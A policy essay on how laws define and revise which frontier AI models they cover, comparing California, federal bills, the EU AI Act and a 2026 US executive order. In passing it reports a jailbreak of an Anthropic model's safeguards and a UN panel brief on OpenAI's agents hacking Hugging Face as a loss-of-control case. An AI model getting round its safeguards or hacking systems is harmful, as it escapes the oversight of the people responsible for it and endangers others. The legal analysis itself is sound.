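Even if the department files a good recommendation on the due date and legislators accept it without argument, the new threshold would not apply until 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it in sooner. California bills normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability would be about six times too high when it took effect.

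The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that waiting for legislators to revise a definition may be tolerable in a state that passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. But it warns that Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change. It concludes that a federal version of SB 53 would need an agency with authority to adjust which models and developers the law covers.

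### An agency that sets the number

Drafts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used several methods for revising the definition of the models it covered. Under the version the state senate passed that May, no one would have had to update the definition, because its performance clause covered models that matched, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller models would have come under the bill automatically.

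The bill's clause would have been hard to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Developers would therefore have had to compare their models with one that nobody was known to have built, by estimating how it would have scored. A court might have had to decide years later whether the estimate was reasonable.

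Amendments proposed in the California Assembly would have let the Frontier Model Division, an office already in the bill, update the definition from 2027. Legislators later moved the task to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency was to issue new regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, with the approval of a Board of Frontier Models. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted.

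The final bill let the agency change only two numbers, the training threshold of 10^26 operations and the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for developers who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. Each threshold came with a minimum cost, $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, that only the legislature could change. Arnold and Bernardo write that the final draft had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. That is true of the dollar figures, but the bill let the agency reset the compute thresholds.

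The bill's fixed cost threshold of $100 million would have weakened the agency's power to set the compute threshold. At two dollars an hour for an Nvidia A100 running at its rated speed, $100 million buys about 5.6 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, but a model trained with between 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 operations would have cost too little to be covered. If computing became half as expensive, even a model trained with 10^26 operations would have cost too little. As computing got cheaper each year, the agency would have had less power to widen the bill's coverage, though it could still have narrowed it.

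### A legislature with a veto

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, more discretion. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations above which the act presumes systemic risk, and it can supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge a model. The act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change.

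The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote to pass it. Once it adopts one, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either body can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt these acts. The EU treaties allow the Commission to change only "non-essential elements" of a law this way, so it could not rewrite the purpose of the systemic-risk category.

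The main difference from California is that if legislators do nothing, the new number takes effect in the EU, while California keeps the old one. Inaction is common in any legislature, so the European rule makes a definition much more likely to stay current, and elected politicians can still block a change they dislike.

Congress cannot copy the European Parliament's control over delegated definitions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. To cancel an agency's rule, both chambers must pass a resolution and send it to the president, who can veto it and whose administration usually issued the rule. Congress therefore has less control than the European Parliament after it delegates a definition to an agency, which gives it a reason to write tighter limits into the original statute.

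### Bills pending in late 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have a federal agency set the threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as part of a wider framework, the Great American AI Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which draws on the sponsors' summary, describes a starting threshold of 10^26 operations that can be adjusted by rule as technology changes. An under secretary of commerce would write the rules on frameworks, outside verifiers and criteria for modification. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

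If it passes, it could also affect California's definition, because SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to follow a federal definition where that suits the state act's purposes. Federal officials would then do much of the revising for both definitions.

California's next step may go well beyond advice. In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that included a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would cap the share of computing power that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them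 wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

A second article in the same outlet, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a narrower power, which the office could use only after certain findings that AI was advancing dangerously fast. A standing power to move a limit every three months would be far broader. Quarterly changes would also be hard to make under California's usual procedure, because public comment takes at least 45 days and the state's legal review can take another 30 working days, nearly filling the quarter. The bill would probably need an exemption or a simplified process.

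The office would adjust limits on conduct, but somebody would still have to define that conduct. Newsroom America describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its successor without human input. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* uses the term for AI that fully automates AI research. The Focal's first article uses it more loosely, for AI systems that build more capable successors. A laboratory where engineers approve each step of mostly automated research might fit this last description but not the other two. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but didn't name them, so the bill also needs a measure of speed.

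### When the measure stops working

The US government has already tried to regulate computing with a number that officials could revise. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) it could perform. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and *Legal Considerations* recounts that the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. The George W. Bush administration raised it again in January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for exports to countries such as China and Russia.

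Eventually raising the limit no longer helped, because MTOPS had become a poor measure. It rated a machine's theoretical speed, but buyers could link many machines below the limit to get the performance of one above it. The controls were ineffective at best for several years. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a formula that weighted processors by type.

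Training compute could fail in a similar way. Distillation and long inference let a developer gain capability that the legal compute total doesn't reflect, much as linking machines gave buyers speed that MTOPS didn't count. An agency that can change only the number can lower the threshold, but a lower threshold still treats a distilled model and an ordinary model of the same size alike. SB 1047's agency would have had this problem. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary might have it too, depending on whether the power to adjust "thresholds" includes replacing compute with another measure. California's Department of Technology can't change anything itself, but it can recommend any measure.

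Computer makers lost sales whenever the export limit was too low, so they had a strong reason to push the government to revise it. When a threshold is too high, the people at risk are scattered and mostly unaware of it. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore tend to hear from companies that want less coverage. Anthropic's proposal for a threshold of 10^25 is an exception, but a regulator cannot count on the largest companies it oversees to ask for more regulation.

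### How long a federal rule takes

An agency normally changes a definition in a federal regulation through notice and comment. It publishes the proposed change, invites the public to respond, answers the significant comments and publishes a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. Economically significant rules also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, for a cost-benefit review that typically adds several months.

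*Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates for the whole process ranging from six months to more than four years. By their own internal estimates, the Food and Drug Administration takes three and a half years on average and the Department of Transportation takes one and a half. Van Arsdale and Frazier expect minor changes to a definition to go faster.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as estimated, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, 15 in eighteen months and 530 in three and a half years. If a department proposed the right threshold but took eighteen months to adopt it, the threshold would be 15 times too high by then. The department might also be slower than the California legislature. Agencies usually act faster than Congress, but delegating a definition to an agency does not by itself ensure that it can be revised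 quickly.

An agency can skip some or all of the usual rulemaking process for "good cause", such as an emergency. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2023, it waived the usual 30-day wait. In *Riverbend Farms*, a 1992 case, a federal appeals court accepted that officials who set weekly limits on sales of farm produce could not give a month's notice, because nobody could predict the weather and the market that far ahead. An AI agency could make a similar argument about sudden technical progress, but it would have difficulty claiming an emergency for a definition it reviews every January.

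Congress has more reliable options. It can set a deadline, shorten the comment period, exempt the rule from White House review, or let an agency apply a new number first and take comments afterwards. It could also authorise a formula, such as one that lowers the threshold by a stated fraction each year until the agency decides otherwise. One round of notice and comment would then cover several years of changes, and developers would know the thresholds in advance. The agency would still have to correct the formula if progress were faster or slower than expected.

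All these shortcuts leave outsiders less time to find mistakes. Public comments matter for a compute threshold because university researchers and small companies may know about training methods or costs that officials have missed. A short comment period on a narrow change seems better than none.

### Small electric motors and the end of Chevron

A company that dislikes an agency's definition can ask a court to strike it down. From 1984 to 2024, federal judges decided such cases under the *Chevron* doctrine. If the statute was ambiguous, they accepted the agency's reasonable interpretation, even if they would have preferred another.

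A case about electric motors shows how much this could matter. A federal energy law allowed the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Congress had defined the term, partly by reference to a 1987 technical standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), but the definition left it unclear whether some motors qualified. In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors from a quarter horsepower to three horsepower. NEMA sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower was too powerful to be small.

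In *NEMA v. Department of Energy* (2011), the appeals court found the statute ambiguous about motors between one and three horsepower. It considered the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule without having to decide whether the department or the manufacturers had the better interpretation.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now reach their own view of what a statute means. They can give weight to an agency's interpretation, but only as far as its reasoning persuades them. In a dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would now play a commanding role in scientific and technical questions, such as the rules for AI development.

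If NEMA brought its case today, the court would choose whichever of the two definitions fitted the statute better, and ambiguity in the statute would no longer favour the department. The department might well still win. It could explain why motors above one horsepower belong with smaller ones, and a judge might agree. It could also argue that Congress implicitly let it decide which motors were small by telling it to write standards for small motors, though *Legal Considerations* describes this argument as probably less likely to succeed than the one that won in 2011.

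A numerical definition of a frontier model could be especially vulnerable in court. For example, Congress could impose reporting duties on "the most capable foundation models" without saying who should define them. If the Commerce Department then set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a developer with a model at 2 × 10^25 could argue that its model was far from the most capable. Under *Chevron*, the department would have needed only a reasonable explanation for its threshold. A judge must now decide what the phrase means, and no dictionary or statutory history will show that it means 10^25 rather than 5 × 10^25.

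Congress can avoid most of this trouble by telling the agency to choose the number. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can delegate the power to define a term, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. For example, the US pesticide law defines "pest" to include organisms that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be pests. Because Congress can delegate in this way, *Legal Considerations* argues that Kagan's warning somewhat overstates the effect on AI. An explicit power to adjust thresholds by rule, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be much safer than an implied one, but it might not cover a switch from compute to capability.

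Courts can also uphold an agency's definition without giving it special deference. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold a federal rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms. The statute covers weapons that can readily be converted to fire, and the majority thought at least some kits plainly qualified, including one that a novice had assembled in 21 minutes. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court did not decide how unfinished a kit must be to fall outside it. The case suggests that an agency's definition is most likely to survive when the statute's own words already cover the clear cases.

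*Loper Bright* applies to federal agencies. California courts review state regulations under state law, which has long given considerable respect to the choices an agency makes when it writes rules under a delegated power, and less to its interpretations of a statute. An explicit delegation therefore helps an agency in a similar way in both systems.

### How much power Congress can hand over

A broad delegation gives an agency room to replace an outdated measure, but it can be challenged under two constitutional doctrines. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to move power generation away from coal. In an important earlier case, the Food and Drug Administration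 had claimed authority over tobacco by defining nicotine as a "drug" and cigarettes as "devices" for delivering it, and in 2000 the Court held that Congress had not given it that authority.

Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining frontier AI could plausibly count as a major question in some contexts. Much would depend on the duties the definition triggers. An agency that lowers a threshold so that ten more companies must publish safety documents has not obviously decided a question of national importance. If the same threshold determined who could train a model at all, a court would probably want much clearer authorization from Congress.

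The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its legislative power. Under current law, a statute satisfies the doctrine if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts have accepted very general ones, such as an instruction to be fair and equitable. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a much stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in details. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, the Court kept the existing test by six votes to three.

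The more power Congress delegates to an agency, the more guidance it must give. It need say little about how to define a minor technical term, but it must give substantial guidance for a scheme that could affect the whole economy. A statute for frontier models can meet that requirement by stating the purpose of its threshold, such as covering models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. An agency could then justify changing the threshold's number, or perhaps what it measures, by showing that the change serves that purpose.

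### Overreach and uncertainty

Arnold and Bernardo consider updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, but they take three objections seriously. Companies can't plan if the rules change unpredictably. Officials might stretch a law about extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots, or increase the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. An agency might also lack the knowledge to revise a definition well. They propose addressing these problems with reviews at predictable intervals, limits on what a revision can do, a clause stating the law's purpose, and an agency with enough expertise, data and staff.

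Fixed review dates remove much of the uncertainty. If a threshold can change only in January, developers can plan around it more easily than if it could change at any time. But a large project may run past the next review, and with quarterly reviews the threshold could change several times before the project ends. A law could solve this by fixing a model's status on the day its training begins, though a developer could then rush to start a run before a stricter threshold took effect.

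Limits on the size of each change involve a harder trade-off. If an agency could only halve the threshold each year, after three years it could have lowered it from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25. The compute needed for the same ability, falling sixfold a year, would have dropped to 4.6 × 10^23. The threshold would then be 27 times too high even if the agency had used its full power every year. A limit of tenfold a year would leave enough room, but it would alarm people who fear overreach.

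Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that a tenfold change in the threshold is less drastic than it sounds. On their figures for the end of 2028, cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered. The burden could still be heavy for newly covered developers, but a separate exemption for small companies would help them more than a tight limit on changes to the threshold.

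A purpose clause helps only if it specifies which purpose the definition serves. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the term "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which gives little guidance to people who disagree about where the frontier is. Arnold and Bernardo's sample clause would limit revisions to the most advanced models in at least one domain, or to those that substantially increase the risk of a stated harm. That is better, but the first half can justify a higher compute threshold while the second justifies a lower one. An official free to choose either half could justify almost any number, so legislators would need to choose one half or say which takes priority.

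In California, the most serious of the three objections is probably the agency's lack of knowledge. The state has given the review to a department that runs computing projects and cannot compel companies to disclose their training figures. Becker's bill would require monthly reports on how leading developers use their computing power, checked by independent evaluators. Even if legislators rejected the bill's quarterly limits, those reports would give the state some of the evidence it needs to revise SB 53's threshold.

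## Designation by a regulator

A regulator with the power to designate models can add a capable model to a regulated category even if it falls below the legal threshold, without waiting for the threshold to change. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission that power, together with a published threshold and a procedure for developers who disagree. The US government also began to single out particular models in 2026, through an executive order and then export controls, but with much less procedure.

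### What the EU counts as general-purpose

The act requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be usable in many other products. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. A small developer can't easily tell from these words whether its language model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an "indicative criterion", under which a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

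The figure of 10^23 operations comes from a recital in the act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. By the usual estimate, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained those models purely for research.

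The guidelines allow for the criterion being wrong in either direction. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but only transcribes speech is above the compute threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose because its tasks are too narrow. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Hard cases therefore still depend on the original wording, and the guidelines do not specify how many tasks are enough.

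The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the act. But the Commission alone enforces these parts of the act and has said it will follow its own interpretation, so a company that prefers another reading has to be ready to defend it.

### When a modified model counts as new

The Commission treats any changes the original developer makes to a model after its main training run, including updates after release, as part of the same model's life. The developer therefore has to keep adding to one total of training compute and can't restart the count by renaming an update.

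A company that modifies another company's model becomes a "provider", with its own duties, only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger.

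Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The second company becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. If the original developer keeps its total secret and the second company can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 10^25 operations on its changes would then be a provider, but it would not be one if it knew the true total, so its duties would depend on whether a competitor disclosed that total. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold for now.

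### Notification and rebuttal

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

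The Commission expects a developer to estimate the model's total compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer must report the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking the total in case it crosses that threshold.

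When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the Commission will ask whether its evidence is "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. That evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. Showing that a highly capable model has been made safe does not exempt it, because the Commission regards safety measures as among the category's requirements.

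The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument. If it plans to reject the argument, it must send the developer a draft decision, give access to the file and hear the developer's response. It must give reasons for its final decision. If it accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission also expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve, while California's law leaves open whether its bar is fixed. A developer whose model took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train could therefore argue to the Commission in late 2026 that its model was well behind the best ones. The developer would have to rely on benchmark results, because low compute alone would be weak evidence after Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models.

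### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that took fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. Annex XIII to the act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
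- training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- its number of registered end users

These criteria address several gaps in a compute threshold. The small distilled model in the earlier example falls far below the EU's threshold. If it scored nearly as well as the model it was distilled from, or if thousands of European companies relied on it, the Commission would have grounds to designate it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by a Washington think tank, lists this power to designate models as one of the main differences between the EU system and US state bills.

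A developer whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but only with new and detailed reasons. Article 52 provides no equivalent for a model that entered the category through the presumption. Its developer can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the article does not cover what happens if the model is no longer exceptional years later.

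The threshold was still 10^25 in late November 2026, more than two years after the act entered into force, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold or accepted any rebuttal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but not its reasons for including or omitting a model, so even a complete list would not show outsiders how strictly it judges rebuttals.

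### How twenty jurisdictions define the category

Few other governments have given a regulator this power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It found definitions of general-purpose AI, or of a related class such as generative AI, in seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions. Fifteen of those cover a model if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate.

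Definitions were also scarce in binding instruments, where they would matter most. Fifteen of the twenty in the sample imposed duties without defining the class of AI, while nearly half of the non-binding documents defined it. More than two-thirds of the 52 definitions did not mention the ability to perform various tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose, and many just listed types of content such as text and images.

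The EU was the only jurisdiction whose definitions touched all six features that Schwab and colleagues looked for. They acknowledge that they built their list partly from the EU act, so this result is little evidence that the EU definition is a good one. The finding about binding laws is more robust because it depends only on whether a law contains a definition. It suggests that in much of the world a court or an existing regulator will have to work out what the category covers when a dispute arises.

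### The American order of June 2026

The study left out the United States and all national security rules, though American federal policy on frontier models in 2026 was mostly about national security. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then drafted an order on government review of such models. According to Lawfare, it cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, some of whom feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Twelve days later, President Trump signed a version that cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

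The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) concerns "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. On this wording, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

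Under the framework the order calls for, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

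The NSA director therefore sets the definition, can revise it without public notice, and applies it to each model. No one is assigned to review the result. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's parent department already had a centre that tested frontier models under agreements with five leading developers. The order gives NIST a part in designing the process but does not list it among those the director must consult on the determination.

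### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and well before the framework existed, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a government licence. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it suspended both models for everyone. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* relays a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the risk was no different from that of models already on the market and did not justify a recall.

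The department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Commerce first eased its ban. The company said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the company had just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, took a similar view of the action against Anthropic, calling the directive the same mandatory preclearance that the June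 order had disclaimed, with even less process.

According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that the law fits AI models badly because export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, but a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. The Commerce Department's export bureau has also said that potential access is not a release. The department could have put models on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights belonged to the AI Diffusion Framework, which the administration had abandoned.

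Commerce restricted two named products without first saying what kind of product it meant to restrict. It could not use the order's own category, because nobody had yet determined which models that category covered.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had 60 days to produce the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in early August the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview given to big companies. A developer that had not received the preview could find out which of its models the framework covered only by asking the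 government.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents in early November, despite an agreement with the nonprofit two months earlier.

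### What discretion can catch

Much of the criticism is about how the administration used its discretion, but discretion has advantages. An official can judge a model by what it does, so a developer gains nothing by training it with slightly fewer operations than a threshold. If the government keeps its test questions secret, developers can't train a model to pass or fail them, and an intelligence agency has experience keeping secrets.

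Discretion also lets a regulator act quickly. A jailbreak discovered after release would not change a model's training compute, and a federal agency would need months to amend a rule in response. Commerce acted by letter instead. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to attach conditions, including disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

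But speed and flexibility do not show that the government's decisions were accurate. Anthropic claimed that other models carried the same risk. If so, the government restricted one model and missed several like it. If not, it lifted the restrictions within three weeks without publishing evidence that the danger had passed. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and the EU has no public record of designations to compare.

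The two systems can be compared on the protections they give a developer.

| Safeguard | EU: models with systemic risk | US: covered frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Threshold, guidelines and Annex XIII | None; the benchmark is classified |
| Reasons for a decision | Owed to the developer on a rebuttal | None required |
| Chance to respond first | Yes, before the Commission rejects a rebuttal | None specified |
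| Deadline for the regulator | None in Article 52 | None for deciding whether a model is covered |
| Reassessment | Every six months for designated models, on new evidence | None specified |
| Appeal to a court | EU courts can annul a decision | The order creates no enforceable rights |

### Predictability and delay

In the EU, a developer planning a training run can work out most of its obligations by calculation, and the designation power adds uncertainty mainly for unusual models below the threshold. In the United States, the developer has to ask the government which obligations will apply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for a reply and no standard for designation, and that the classified record leaves developers little basis for a challenge. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based"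 in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

The NSA could publish its rule while keeping the test secret, much as examiners publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. It could state what kinds of hacking it tests, roughly how skilled a model must be to count, and how long a decision takes. Some detail might still help an adversary, but it is hard to see why the procedure would.

Neither system sets the regulator a deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and this is the EU's clearest weakness. Because the extra duties apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal, the Commission loses nothing by answering slowly, and a developer with a good case may comply for months with rules not meant for it. A legislature could fix this by having a rebuttal succeed if the regulator has not answered within, say, 90 days. That would favour developers whenever the regulator was short of staff,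 so the law would also have to let officials reopen the decision.

### Political pressure

Unlike a statutory number, which applies to every company alike, an official with discretion can be harder on some companies than on others. Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration since February 2026, when it refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had never before applied to an American company. Just Security reports that some observers suspected the export controls were retaliation, since it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. No public evidence settles whether they were, and the jailbreak is another possible explanation.

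The natural safeguard is to require the regulator to publish its reasons. If Commerce had been required to explain what was special about Fable 5, testers could have tried the same jailbreak on rival models. A court could have done more, but the federal export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim.

The Commission is a political body too, and it negotiates with governments that want lighter treatment for their companies. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. In Europe, the more likely failure is that the Commission leaves a powerful company alone. The EU's safeguards do little to prevent this, because they protect developers from wrongful inclusion. A developer whose rebuttal is rejected gets reasons and can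 go to court, but the public gets no explanation when a model stays off the list. Publishing a short summary of each accepted rebuttal, with trade secrets removed, would help.

### Whose evidence

A regulator with wide discretion may still have to rely on the developer's information. In the EU, the developer estimates its own compute, chooses the method, and supplies the benchmark results if it contests designation. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking reported compute. A company that estimates its total at 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold, does not have to notify the Commission. If a developer fails to report a model that it should have, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer, but it first has to discover the failure, and outside estimates of compute are unreliable.

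The American approach is better in principle on this point. Government testers get access to the model itself and run their own benchmark, so they do not have to trust the developer's account of what it can do. But they get that access only if the developer volunteers it. The Commission, by contrast, can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the act and can demand access, backed by fines. To use that power well, the Commission needs people who can run a difficult test and recognise when a developer's explanation is wrong.

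## Expert panels

A regulator whose staff cannot run a difficult test can appoint a panel of outside experts to run it. Panels differ mainly in the effect of their answers. Officials may ignore an advisory panel's opinion. Some panels can also force officials to look at a case, although the officials still decide it. A few panels decide the matter themselves, and their decisions change other people's duties or payments.

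Most scientific panels only advise, as drug advisory committees in the United States do. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from all regions, is also advisory. In September 2026 it published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief uses "loss of control" for cases where people can't count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. No government has to adopt that definition, but a legislature could copy it.

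### Sixty experts for the EU

The EU's scientific panel does more than advise. Its members help test and classify general-purpose models for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on those models. They can also make the office consider a particular model.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), experts apply to the panel through an open call, and the Commission appoints up to 60 of them for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of those countries. In the Commission's published list, 11 of the 60 members come from elsewhere, one below the maximum. Most members work in universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair.

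During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest that people could reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant facts about close family. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss experts who break the rules.

These rules have two gaps. They apply only during the term, so an expert can join the panel straight from a developer and go to work for one straight afterwards. They also restrict the expert's own contracts but not those of the expert's employer, and some research organisations test models under agreements with developers. The declaration should reveal such a tie, but the regulation lets the secretariat decide how to respond.

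### What a qualified alert does

A "qualified alert" is the panel's formal warning about a particular model. Under the text of the act, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The second ground lets the panel challenge a model's absence from the category, even if its developer never notified the Commission. An alert needs votes from a majority of the members, or 31 when the panel is full.

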